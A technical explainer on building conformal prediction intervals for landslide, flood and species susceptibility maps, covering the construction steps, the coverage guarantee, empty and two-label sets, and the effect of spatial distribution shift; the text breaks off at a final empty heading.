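# Conformal prediction intervals for classifier susceptibility scores: construction, coverage and spatial distribution shift

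## Susceptibility maps, their scores and the data behind them

A susceptibility map shows which parts of a region are more prone to an event such as a flood, a landslide, a wildfire or the presence of a species. A statistical model gives each small cell of the map a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores where the estimated likelihood of the event is higher. Conformal prediction uses the model's errors at places held out of training to put an interval around each score, with a stated coverage level that is usually 90%. Actual coverage on a real map depends largely on how closely the mapped area resembles those held-out places.

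*A review of statistically-based landslide susceptibility models* (Reichenbach, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) defines susceptibility as the likelihood of a landslide in an area given the local terrain. Susceptibility concerns where slopes will fail. "Hazard" covers when and how often they will fail and how large the slides will be, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. Susceptibility mapping relies on the assumption that slopes will fail in future under the conditions in which they failed before. Land-use planners are among the main users of the maps. *Assessing the quality of landslide susceptibility maps* (Petschko and colleagues, 2014) describes zoning plans that use them to keep development out of undesirable locations.

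### From inventory to score

The method for making a susceptibility map barely changes from one hazard to another. Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt (2025), in *Evolution of Data-driven Single- and Multi-Hazard Susceptibility Mapping*, derived one general algorithm from reviews of flood and landslide mapping, and found that bushfire studies follow it too. The analyst starts with an inventory, a labelled list of places where someone recorded the event, and adds sampled places with no recorded event. Map layers supply the environmental features of each place, such as slope, rainfall, rock type, land cover and distance to the nearest river. The analyst trains a classifier on most of these places, typically 70% or 80%, to tell the event places from the others, and tests it on the rest. The analyst then runs the trained classifier on every cell in the region, most of which have no label.

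For a cell with features x, the classifier outputs a susceptibility score, p(x). A planner wants the event probability, π(x), which is the true chance of the event at a place with those features. Nobody observes π(x), since the inventory records only whether the event happened.

A storm on 1 October 2009 set off more than 1,000 shallow landslides in and around the Briga catchment in Sicily, and surveyors mapped them from field visits and aerial photographs. Rossi and Reichenbach (2016) used part of that catchment as a demonstration in *LAND-SE*, a paper on their software for landslide mapping. They divided the terrain once into 238 slope units, bounded by streams and ridges, and once into about five million cells one metre across. Elevation, slope, land use and the presence of older landslides served as features. Reichenbach and colleagues found grid cells in 86.4% of the 565 papers they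 reviewed, although they point out that a square cell has no physical relationship to a landslide, and that a lone "stable" cell surrounded by "unstable" ones is hard to use.

Landslide inventories are incomplete because erosion, regrowing vegetation and ploughing erase the traces of old landslides, especially small ones. Reichenbach and colleagues consider consistency more important than completeness, since landslides that are missing evenly do limited harm. Gaps are more of a problem when surveyors have covered one area more thoroughly than another. Of the papers Reichenbach and colleagues reviewed, 23.6% relied on an inventory of a single storm, snowmelt or earthquake, in which the pattern of landslides depends on the trigger as well as the terrain.

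The non-event places in the list are even less reliable. Analysts usually pick them at random from locations with no recorded event, but some of these may have had an event that nobody recorded. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Landslide susceptibility assessment using machine learning with a novel SHAP-based sampling strategy*, note that non-landslide samples chosen this way are less certain than the landslide samples. Ecologists face the same problem and call such points pseudo-absences. Poisot (2024), in *Conformal Prediction quantifies the uncertainty of Species Distribution Models*, uses the example of reported Sasquatch sightings in the western United States. These are probably misidentified black bears, but they have the clustering and uneven search effort of ordinary wildlife records. There are no recorded absences, so Poisot drew pseudo-absences at least 10 kilometres from any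 sighting and used twice as many of them as presences, a ratio Poisot describes as arbitrary. That ratio also raises or lowers the scores, which is one reason p(x) need not equal π(x).

### What a single score leaves out

Mapmakers often sort the scores into classes before printing them. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) uses five classes, from "very low" to "very high", and compares maps from three models of the same area. All three put the highest class mainly in the mountainous east and the lower classes in the flatter west. Inside the "high" areas, one model marked patches as "very low" where the other two tended towards "moderate", a disagreement that a planner with only one of the maps would not see.

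The same difficulty arises within one map. Suppose two cells both score 0.7. The first lies on a type of slope that appears hundreds of times in the inventory, and about seven in ten of those slopes failed. The second lies on a rock type with only four entries in the inventory, so the classifier extrapolated its score from other rocks. It might be sensible to refuse building permission on the first and send a geologist to the second, but the map shows both in the same colour. Similarly, *BATIS* (2025), a study of species distribution models, reports that estimates of how often a species occurs at a location can be poor when there are few observations there. Reichenbach and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty of each mapping unit because planning rules may need to differ between units with low and high uncertainty.

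Even the well-supported 0.7 leaves the outcome at a particular slope uncertain, because three in ten such slopes held. This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about the value of π(x). More data reduce the uncertainty about π(x), but they reduce the uncertainty about the outcome only if they include new features that separate the slopes that fail from those that hold.

Most papers report accuracy as the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen place with an event scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one. The AUC is a single number for a whole test set, so it doesn't show how uncertain the score at any one place is. It also depends only on the ranking of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

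Before conformal methods, researchers who wanted a measure of uncertainty for each cell generally ran the model many times. Guzzetti, Reichenbach and colleagues (2006) did so for the Collazzone area of central Italy in *Estimating the quality of landslide susceptibility models*. Their main model used 46 environmental variables and classified 77.0% of 894 mapping units correctly. They then built 350 more models from the same landslide and thematic data, varying the number of mapping units. They took the variation in each unit's score as its error and plotted these errors on a second map. Rossi and Reichenbach built a related procedure, the bootstrap, into their software. It repeatedly draws a new training set at random from the original, with replacement, and retrains the model. The user chooses the number of repetitions, and each mapping unit gets a mean score and a standard deviation.

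Reichenbach and colleagues found that only 17 of 565 papers (3.0%) estimated model uncertainty in any form. In the wider field of Earth observation, Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, found uncertainty information in only 22.5% of the datasets they reviewed. Some researchers still estimate uncertainty with repeated runs. Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Global landslide susceptibility mapping*, ran 50 simulations with varied inputs to give each pixel of a world map a confidence interval. They built the map at one-kilometre resolution from more than two million recorded landslides.

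These methods measure stability, meaning how far a score moves when the analyst disturbs the data. This is useful, but the planner needs more. All 350 Collazzone models used the same landslide inventory, so an error in the inventory would affect every model and might not widen the spread at all. A standard deviation of 0.05 also carries no guarantee of how often the truth lies within it. For validation data, the software of Rossi and Reichenbach estimates uncertainty from a curve fitted to the means and standard deviations of the training units. This curve gives the same uncertainty to any two units with the same mean score, so it would not distinguish the two cells at 0.7 either.

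### Conformal prediction and its arrival in mapping

Conformal prediction starts from the model's errors. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and their students developed it over the following years. The early form repeated much of its computation for each new case, which is slow with a large model. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced what most people now call split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and takes the width of the intervals from a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training and used only for this. The method works with any classifier and does not require the data to follow a particular distribution. Mapmakers adopted it much later. Davis, Groom and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible WiSDM*, published risk maps for invasive species with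 a confidence value for every square kilometre, and the same year Singh and colleagues released conformal tools that run inside Google Earth Engine, a platform for analysing satellite data. Poisot posted the Sasquatch preprint in November 2024 and revised it in December 2025. By spring 2026, Tregubova, Clappe and colleagues (2026) had applied the method to ecosystem maps of the Oslo region in *Spatially-explicit uncertainty assessment of ecosystem extent mapping*. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, had also used it for a flash flood map of Himachal Pradesh in northern India, which they describe as the first of its kind.

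Conformal uncertainty is related to bootstrap spread but does not simply reproduce it. Poisot compared the two on the Sasquatch data, using a conformal classifier and 100 bootstrap samples. Cells that the conformal method marked as uncertain tended to have a larger bootstrap spread, but the spreads of certain and uncertain cells overlapped considerably, and no cut-off would have picked out the same cells. Some cells with a large spread were still classified as certain presences. Poisot interprets a large bootstrap spread as marking a good place to collect more records, and conformal uncertainty as marking a place where presence or absence is hard to determine from the available evidence. The comparison covers only one model and one unusual dataset, but the two procedures measure different enough things that some disagreement is to be expected with other models and data too.

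### Exchangeability and the three kinds of shift

The coverage level depends on the assumption that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Suppose an analyst draws 201 labelled cells at random from one valley, uses 200 as the calibration set and keeps the last for testing. If someone shuffled all 201, nothing about the cells would reveal which one was the test cell, so they are exchangeable. This is true even though neighbouring cells share soil and rainfall and often share a label, because exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If the test cell instead came from a drier and higher valley 300 kilometres away, its features might well identify it, and the errors in the first valley would no longer be a reliable guide to the error there.

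Poisot writes that data with a spatial structure will almost never meet the exchangeability assumption. This describes most maps in use, because recorded events cluster where people looked or where the storm struck, while the map covers every other cell as well. Random sampling within one region can secure exchangeability for test places drawn the same way, but not for the target region, the area where the map will be used and where labels are few or absent.

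The remedy for a departure from exchangeability depends on its form. In a covariate shift, the mix of features changes between regions while the event probability at given features stays the same. For example, a landslide model might be calibrated in a broad valley of mostly gentle slopes and then applied to a neighbouring gorge with the same rock and rainfall. A 35-degree slope is equally likely to fail in either place, but the gorge has far more slopes that steep. The mix can also change in one place over time. Reichenbach and colleagues report that in north-east Sicily, forest gave way to bare soil between 1954 and 2009, and the proportion of unstable terrain rose.

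In a label shift, the share of events changes while the features of event places and of non-event places stay the same. For example, the core of a storm may cross one catchment and its edge the next. The slopes that fail have the same mix of features in both catchments, as do the slopes that hold, but 8% of slopes fail in the first and 2% in the second. The event probability for a slope with given features is therefore lower in the second catchment, and the odds of failure are lower by the same factor, a little over four, whatever those features are.

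A concept shift is a change in the event probability at given features that follows no such simple rule, or at least none known in advance. Reichenbach and colleagues describe an example from Umbria, in central Italy, where forest was a good predictor of stable slopes in the Tescio catchment and of unstable slopes in the nearby Carpina catchment. A model fitted to the Tescio data would therefore rate forested slopes in Carpina as too stable. The two results come from separate studies, however, and forest may be standing in for a property of the ground that neither model included. That would make little difference to the map's user, because a missing feature that varies between regions still produces a concept shift in the remaining features.

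Real regions can differ in all these ways at once. An analyst can detect a change in the mix of features without labels from the target region. The reversal between Tescio and Carpina would not show up in the features, so finding it requires records of where slopes failed.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has three senses in this literature, and Poisot uses the first two. In conformal prediction, it is the step that sets the width of the intervals using held-out data, called the calibration set. In forecasting and machine learning more generally, a score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 30% of the places scored 0.3 have the event. Landslide researchers, including Reichenbach and colleagues, also use "calibrate" to mean training the model.

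Neither property implies the other. A classifier whose scores are all much too high can still have the promised coverage after the conformal step, as long as exchangeability holds, though its results will tend to be vaguer. Conversely, if 10% of the cells in a region have the event and a classifier gives every cell a score of 0.1, its scores match the observed frequency exactly, but the map is useless because it doesn't distinguish between cells.

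## Building the interval step by step

Every interval on a conformal susceptibility map depends on one number, the threshold q, which the analyst calculates from the classifier's errors in the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure for classifiers in general, and Sharma and Sharma followed it for their flood map of Himachal Pradesh. The analyst first chooses an error rate α, usually 0.1. The nominal coverage, which is the share of outcomes the intervals are meant to contain, is then 1 − α, or 90%.

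1. Divide the labelled places at random into a training set, a calibration set of n places and, for checking the result, a test set. Sharma and Sharma used 60%, 20% and 20%.
2. Train the classifier on the training set alone.
3. For each calibration place, take the score that the classifier gives to the place's true label and subtract it from one. The result is the nonconformity score. It equals 1 − p(x) for a place with an event. For a place without one it equals p(x), because the label "no event" has the score 1 − p(x).
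4. Sort the n nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as q. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new place, work out the nonconformity score that each label would have, and keep every label for which it is at most q. These labels form the prediction set.

A slope with a susceptibility score of 0.9 has a nonconformity score of 0.1 if it failed and 0.9 if it did not. Sharma and Sharma had 2,968 calibration places, so their q was the 2,673rd smallest nonconformity score.

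In step 5 the true label is unknown, so the analyst tests both. The prediction set includes label 1 if 1 − p(x) is at most q, and label 0 if p(x) is at most q. The set can therefore contain either label, both or neither.

The calibration places must not influence step 2. If an analyst tries several classifiers and keeps the one with the smallest errors on the calibration set, those errors will tend to be smaller than errors at new places, and q will be too low.

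### The quantile lemma

The coverage guarantee follows from the quantile lemma, a result about ranks with a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019). If we knew the label of a new place, we could compute its nonconformity score, just as we do for the n calibration places. The same trained classifier would produce all n + 1 scores, so if the places are exchangeable, the scores are too.

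We assume for now that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new place's score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions in sorted order. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1).

In practice the analyst doesn't know the new place's score, so they take q to be the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Leaving out the new score does not affect coverage. The new score is at most q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. The prediction set therefore contains the true label exactly when the new score is among those k, which has a chance of k/(n + 1). With k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, that chance is at least 1 − α, and the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1).

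The argument holds for any classifier, although a poor one raises q and so makes the sets larger. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new places, so the coverage with any one calibration set can be somewhat higher or lower.

The "+ 1" in step 4 matters when there are few calibration places. With ten places and a 90% level, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, which covers a new place 91% of the time. Without the "+ 1", it would give the ninth, which covers a new place only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With eight places, the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist. Tibshirani and colleagues set q to infinity in that case, so every prediction set contains both labels. A 90% level therefore needs at least nine calibration places for q to be finite.

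### From prediction set to score interval

Maps usually show a score with a lower and an upper bound instead of a prediction set. Sharma and Sharma define prediction sets as above and then give each pixel two bounds "derived from" the threshold, with no formula linking the two. For labels coded as 0 and 1, the link is short. If the label y is 1, its nonconformity score is 1 − p(x). If y is 0, its nonconformity score is p(x). Both are the distance between the label and the susceptibility score:

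nonconformity score = |y − p(x)|

A label y is in the prediction set exactly when this distance is at most q, that is, when y lies in the score interval p(x) ± q. Cutting the interval off at 0 and 1 removes no labels, because the labels are themselves 0 and 1.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) introduces split conformal prediction with this same distance, but for outcomes that can take any numerical value. The result is a band of constant width around the model's prediction. A score interval on a susceptibility map is such a band, applied to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. Its 90% is therefore the share of places whose outcome falls inside the interval, not the chance that the interval contains the event probability π(x).

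Suppose there are 19 calibration places and α is 0.1. The position in step 4 is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18. Let the sorted nonconformity scores be 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.84. The 18th score gives q = 0.62. The largest score, 0.84, might come from a slope that failed although the classifier gave it only 0.16. The prediction set for a new place misses the true label only if its nonconformity score ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, so the coverage is exactly 90%. A more accurate classifier might have given q = 0.35 with the same number of places. The table shows the results of applying both thresholds to three scores.

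| Threshold q | Score p(x) | Score interval after cut-off | Width | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.82 | 0.82 | {0} |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | both labels |
| 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 to 1 | 0.87 | {1} |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.55 | 0.55 | {0} |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.70 | empty |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.60 | {1} |

The fifth row is the most likely to mislead a map reader. Its interval, from 0.15 to 0.85, excludes both possible outcomes at that place, 0 and 1, even though it looks like a cautious estimate.

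### What the width depends on

Since q is the same for every cell, all the intervals would have width 2q if they were not cut off at 0 and 1, so the widths vary only because of the cut-off. When q is below 0.5, cells that score between q and 1 − q keep the full width, and the width shrinks steadily to q as the score approaches 0 or 1. When q is above 0.5, the intervals for scores in the middle cover the whole scale, and the width again falls to q at either end. In both cases q and a cell's score determine the width, so a map of widths adds no information to the score map.

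The two cells described earlier both score 0.7, but one is well documented in the inventory and the other is on a rare rock type. With q = 0.35, both get an interval from 0.35 to 1, so the interval does not help a planner distinguish them.

Sharma and Sharma interpret the width at each pixel as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Their intervals are widest in two areas. The first is the transition between the "moderate" and "high" classes, where scores are near 0.5. A constant q produces this pattern on any map, whatever the epistemic uncertainty. The second is the Trans-Himalayan zone, where they attribute the width to the small number of recorded floods from glacial lakes. Their inventory may well be weak there, but with a constant q the intervals would be wide only because the scores are intermediate.

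The interpretation affects their recommendations, which divide the places scoring above 0.70 by interval width. About 1,200 square kilometres with widths under 0.15 get the highest priority for early warning and bridge reinforcement, while about 3,200 square kilometres with wider intervals get monitoring. If q were constant, a narrow interval at a high score would have width 1 − p(x) + q, so dividing by width would just set a second, higher cut-off on the score. But the published numbers do not quite fit a constant q. The mean width on the test data was 0.32, and no width can exceed 2q, so q would have to be at least 0.16. No width can be smaller than q, so no pixel could have a width under 0.15. The map layers seem to use a different rule or threshold from the test intervals, and readers need to know which to tell what the map widths measure.

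### Empty sets and two-label sets

The table contains an empty set and a two-label set, but a single threshold q cannot produce both, because the two labels' nonconformity scores, p(x) and 1 − p(x), add up to 1. If q is 0.5 or more, at least one score is at most q, so no set is empty. If q is below 0.5, at least one score exceeds q, so no set has two labels.

The classifier's accuracy largely determines which kind appears. At a 90% level, q is below 0.5 when the true label scored above 0.5 at about 90% of the calibration places, which means the classifier is about 90% accurate with a cut-off of 0.5. MAPIE's *Set prediction example in the binary classification setting*, a tutorial from a Python library for conformal prediction, demonstrates this with simulated data and a classifier that was 89.1% accurate. At confidence levels above 0.89 every set had at least one label, and below 0.89 some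 sets could be empty.

The mix of labels in the inventory also affects q. If an analyst samples ten non-event places for every event, a classifier that scores every place below 0.5 is 91% accurate, and its q will usually fall below 0.5 even though it identifies no events. Separate thresholds for event and non-event places address this problem.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an idea of how often uninformative sets occur with a reasonably good classifier and a strict level. In 200 runs on a breast cancer dataset at a nominal 98%, 166 sets had one label, 33 had both and one was empty. Both two-label and empty sets could occur presumably because the threshold changed from run to run. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's score, as its nonconformity score. This ranks labels in the same order as one minus the score, so with the threshold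 from step 4 it would give the same sets.

Both kinds of set make the 90% harder to interpret, because a two-label set always contains the true label and an empty set never does. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that a classifier could reach 90% coverage with 80% correct single labels, 10% wrong ones and 10% two-label sets, or with 90% two-label sets and 10% single labels that are all wrong. The second case is extreme, but even in the first, only 80 of every 90 single labels (89%) are correct. Whenever a map has two-label sets, the misses all fall on the single labels, so more than 10% of those are wrong.

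Empty sets have the opposite effect. An example in the documentation of crepes, another Python library, has six classes and a 95% level. The sets missed the true label in 4.0% of test cases. The set was empty in 3.9% of all cases and held a single wrong label in only about 0.1%. *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings* (2020) traces faulty uses of the method to confusion over the terms "validity" and "efficiency". Sets are valid if the promised share of them contain the true label, and efficient if they are small, ideally with one label each. A map can be valid at 90% even if most of its cells are left undecided.

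An analyst can avoid empty sets by filling each one with the higher-scoring label, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) does for object detection. The coverage guarantee still holds, because adding a label to a set can never make it miss the true label. On a map, however, the cells with filled sets look like all the others, even though their scores are near 0.5 and their classifications are the least certain. Marking them as "undecided" would be more useful to a planner.

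MAPIE's developers write in their tutorial that they "don't recommend using set prediction in binary classification settings", and suggest adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies instead. MAPIE's *Theoretical Description Binary Classification* explains that prediction sets are often much less informative with two classes than with many. A set that narrows 1,000 possible labels to ten is informative, but with two labels a set can only contain one or both. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* reports that most prediction sets for images of seven skin conditions became uninformative when the conditions were grouped into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters for treatment. The advice applies directly to susceptibility maps, which start with two labels. The score interval has the same problem because it contains the same labels as the set.

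### Size of the calibration set

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about 500. Without tied scores, average coverage exceeds the nominal level by less than 1/(n + 1). This limit is 5 percentage points with 19 places, 0.2 with 500 and 0.03 with the 2,968 that Sharma and Sharma used. Average coverage is therefore close to 90% even with quite small sets. A large set is useful mainly because coverage then varies less from one calibration set to the next.

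Places used for calibration can't be used for training. This hardly matters with an inventory of many thousands of places, but it does with a small one such as the 238 slope units of the Briga catchment, where a fifth of the data is 48 units. The threshold would then be the 45th smallest value, and a few badly predicted slopes would determine its size. Adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies requires still more data, because that adjustment should not use the places that set q. The MAPIE tutorial holds out 15% of 4,000 simulated points from training, half for adjusting the scores and half for the threshold.

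Full conformal prediction, the original method, needs no separate calibration set, but for the five million one-metre cells of the Briga map it would require ten million training runs, one for each label at each cell. Cross-conformal prediction is a compromise that divides the data into parts, five by default in MAPIE, and computes each place's nonconformity score with a classifier trained on the other parts, so every labelled place is used for both training and calibration. The proven guarantee is weaker, at roughly 80% coverage for a nominal 90%, though actual coverage is usually much closer to the nominal level. This could be a sensible trade for a small landslide inventory, but less so for a satellite-based flood inventory with thousands of points.

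### Ties

The proof above assumes that no two nonconformity scores are equal. With ties, coverage is still at least 1 − α, but it can be noticeably higher. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an upper limit of 1 − α + t/(n + 1), where t is the largest number of scores that share the same value.

Ties are common with some classifiers. One that outputs the share of the five nearest training examples that are positive can only output 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose that, of 99 calibration places, 60 have a nonconformity score of 0, 20 have 0.2, 15 have 0.4 and 4 have 0.6. The 90th smallest score is 0.4, but 95 places score 0.4 or less, so the coverage will be about 95%. Ties also arise with other classifiers when several inventory points fall in the same mapping unit and so share all their features.

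Tibshirani and colleagues note that breaking ties at random restores the tighter limit, and Angelopoulos and Bates report that practitioners usually skip this step. Skipping it seems right for maps, because random tie-breaking could give different prediction sets to two cells with identical features. That would be hard to explain to a planner, and the only benefit would be slightly smaller sets.

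### Other nonconformity scores

The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score that the analyst fixes before looking at the calibration data. But Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in conformal prediction, because it determines how large the sets are and where the errors occur. One minus the true label's score gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates, its coverage tends to be too low for hard cases and too high for easy ones. With q = 0.35, for example, cells that score 0.8 and cells that score 0.97 all get the set {1}. If the scores match observed frequencies, this set is right for 80% of the cells that score 0.8 and 97% of those that score 0.97.

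Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to even this out. The analyst ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their scores, up to and including the true label's, to get the nonconformity score. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that multiplies the true label's score by a random number u between 0 and 1 before adding it. Suppose q is 0.9, about the value it would have if the scores matched observed frequencies. For a cell that scores 0.8, the nonconformity score of label 1 is 0.8u, which is always below 0.9, and that of label 0 is 0.8 + 0.2u, which is below 0.9 half the time. Half of such cells therefore get {1} and half get both labels, so coverage among them is 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or exactly 90%.

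This achieves the aim, but with two labels it makes the set depend on chance, so neighbouring cells with the same score would get different sets even where the ground is no different. Leaving out the random number creates another problem, because the map then depends on a minor software option. A correctly classified place then has a nonconformity score equal to the larger of its two scores, and a misclassified place has a nonconformity score of 1. If the classifier is 95% accurate, q lies above the larger score at roughly nine in ten places or more. Angelopoulos and Bates add labels until the running total reaches q, so all those places get both labels and remain undecided. MAPIE has a setting that leaves out the label that crosses the threshold, and with it every place would get a single label.

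*Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) compared APS with one minus the score on three two-class classifiers from particle physics, all at 90%. One minus the score gave mostly single labels and a few empty sets. APS gave no empty sets and still gave mostly single labels for the two stronger classifiers, but it gave two-label sets more often for the weakest one. For a map, APS therefore offers little beyond avoiding empty sets, which an analyst can do more simply by filling them. An earlier release of MAPIE raised an error when a user combined APS with two-class labels.

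Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to low-ranking labels to keep a long tail of unlikely ones out of the sets, for example in image recognition with a thousand classes. With two labels there is no such tail, and the penalty either applies to the less likely label everywhere or has no effect. RAPS with a penalty of zero is the same as APS, according to DEEL's *Classification*, the manual page of the puncc library.

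Dividing the distance |y − p(x)| by σ(x), an estimate of the model's uncertainty at each place, is a more promising change for maps. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this for numerical outcomes, where the interval becomes the prediction ± q·σ(x). Suppose q is 0.7, and σ is 0.5 for the well-documented cell at 0.7 and 1.1 for the cell on the rare rock type. The first interval runs from 0.35 to 1 and contains only the label 1, while the second covers the whole scale. The planner can now see the difference between the cells, and the average coverage is still guaranteed.

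A second model trained to predict the size of the errors would probably not be a useful source of σ(x). If the scores match observed frequencies, the average distance between label and score is 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), which depends only on the score. The bootstrap spread or the number of similar places in the inventory would add new information. A lower limit on σ(x) is also needed, because dividing by a value close to zero produces very large nonconformity scores at places where the model is stable but the outcome still depends on chance, and these can raise q for the whole map.

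Liu, Sun and colleagues instead combine each pixel's nonconformity score with those of neighbouring pixels. On three standard hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, this made the prediction sets smaller while maintaining coverage. With this method, two cells with the same score could get different sets if their neighbours differed. Each image had more than two land-cover classes, and its labelled pixels were scattered at random among the unlabelled ones. A susceptibility map for a region beyond the inventory meets neither condition.

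### Software

MAPIE, which Sharma and Sharma used, carries out the procedure in three calls. The `fit` call trains the classifier, `conformalize` computes the nonconformity scores on the calibration set, and `predict_set` returns the prediction sets. The default level is 90%, and the default nonconformity score is one minus the true label's score, called LAC ("least ambiguous set-valued classifier"). MAPIE's *Classification* lists APS, RAPS and a top-K score as alternatives. The output is a list of labels for each place, so mapmakers who want score intervals have to compute p(x) ± q themselves and should state that they did.

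Anyone writing their own code needs to check how their software defines a quantile. Angelopoulos and Bates give a line of Python that uses NumPy to compute the quantile at ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n, rounded up to the next data point. Because of the way NumPy counts positions, this returns the 19th of the 19 values in the example above instead of the 18th. The threshold would be 0.84 instead of 0.62, and the coverage 95% instead of 90%. The error can only raise the coverage and never exceeds one position, so it is negligible with hundreds of calibration places. Sorting the values and taking the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ avoids it.

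## What 90% coverage promises

The guarantee behind split conformal prediction, known as marginal coverage, fits on one line:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X stands for the features of one new place, Y for its observed outcome (0 or 1) and C(X) for its prediction set. The probability is taken over the random draws of both the n calibration places and the new place, while the trained classifier stays fixed. If an analyst repeatedly drew a fresh calibration set, computed q and drew one new place, the prediction set would contain that place's outcome in at least 90% of the rounds when α = 0.1. A real analyst draws only one calibration set and applies one q to the whole map, and could easily mistake the 90% for a guarantee about that particular map.

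The 90% coverage applies to the label the inventory would record. In a species map with pseudo-absences, a pseudo-absence therefore counts as a correct "no" even if the animal lives there unseen. Covering the event probability π(x) requires a different kind of interval.

### A single place or score band

The table describes an invented region of 10,000 places. The scores match observed frequencies exactly, the labels contain no errors, and the calibration places come from the same region. With a very large calibration set, q is 0.4.

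| Score p(x) | Places | Places with an event | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7,000 | 280 | {0} | 96% |
| 0.20 | 600 | 120 | {0} | 80% |
| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | {0} | 60% |
| 0.60 | 500 | 300 | {1} | 60% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 320 | {1} | 80% |
| 0.96 | 1,000 | 960 | {1} | 96% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,180 | | 90.8% |

Overall coverage is slightly above 90% because of tied scores, but no single row is at 90%. When scores match observed frequencies, coverage in a score band is p(x) if the set is {1} and 1 − p(x) if it is {0}. For example, places that score 0.6 get the set {1}, which is right only if the event happens, so their coverage is 60%. Higher coverage at the 8,000 places with extreme scores offsets the lower coverage in the middle.

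With a less accurate classifier, coverage is lowest at different scores. In the earlier example with 19 calibration places, the threshold q was 0.62. A place that scores 0.60 gets both labels, so its set always contains the outcome. A place that scores 0.65 gets only {1}, so its coverage is lower, at 65%, even though its prediction is more definite.

Even the 60% is an average over all the cells that score 0.6, some of which might have an event probability of 0.9 and others 0.3. Once q is fixed, coverage at a single cell with the set {1} is exactly its event probability, π(x), so knowing that coverage there was 90% would mean knowing that the event probability was 0.9.

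### The high-risk zone

Suppose a planner uses the map only where the score is 0.6 or higher. In the invented region this zone has 1,900 places, and the sets contain the outcome at 1,580 of them, or 83%. Coverage in the rest of the region is 93%.

The gap could be much wider without breaking the guarantee. At a 90% level, misses make up at most 10% of all places on average. If they all fell in a zone with a share δ of the places, the miss rate there could reach 0.1/δ. Coverage could be as low as 50% in a zone with a fifth of the places, and zero in a zone with a tenth of them. Angelopoulos and Bates give the same example with people, in which the prediction sets are always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10%. Zones of high susceptibility are often small, so the areas that interest a planner are likely to be those where the guarantee is weakest.

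### Places where the event happened

In the invented region, the sets contain the outcome at 96% of the places without an event but at only 72% of the places with one. The limit from the previous section applies here, with δ as the share of events in the calibration set. If the analyst samples one non-event place for every event, the sets must cover at least 80% of event places on average. With ten non-event places for every event, events make up 9% of the calibration set, and the 90% guarantee could hold even if the sets missed every event.

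This can happen even when the classifier has a high AUC. Suppose 500 places in 10,000 have an event. The classifier gives 8,950 of the 9,500 non-event places a score of 0.2 or less. It gives 50 event places a score of 0.8 or more, and the other 450 score between 0.3 and 0.7. The AUC is at least 0.94, because every event place scores higher than those 8,950 non-event places. Exactly 9,000 places have a nonconformity score of 0.2 or less, so q is 0.2 and coverage is 90%. But the sets contain the outcome at only 50 of the 500 event places, and the other 450 get empty sets.

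The same problem occurs in milder form in real data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) tested prediction sets with a nominal level of 95% on a dataset of 4,601 legitimate and spam messages. Over eight runs, the sets missed the true label for 3.64% of the legitimate messages and 9.06% of the spam. When Vovk calibrated the two classes separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. In the skin-image experiment in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, coverage was above the nominal level for common moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. In both experiments, coverage was lower for the rarer and more troublesome classes, as it would be for landslides or floods on a map.

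### What no method can guarantee

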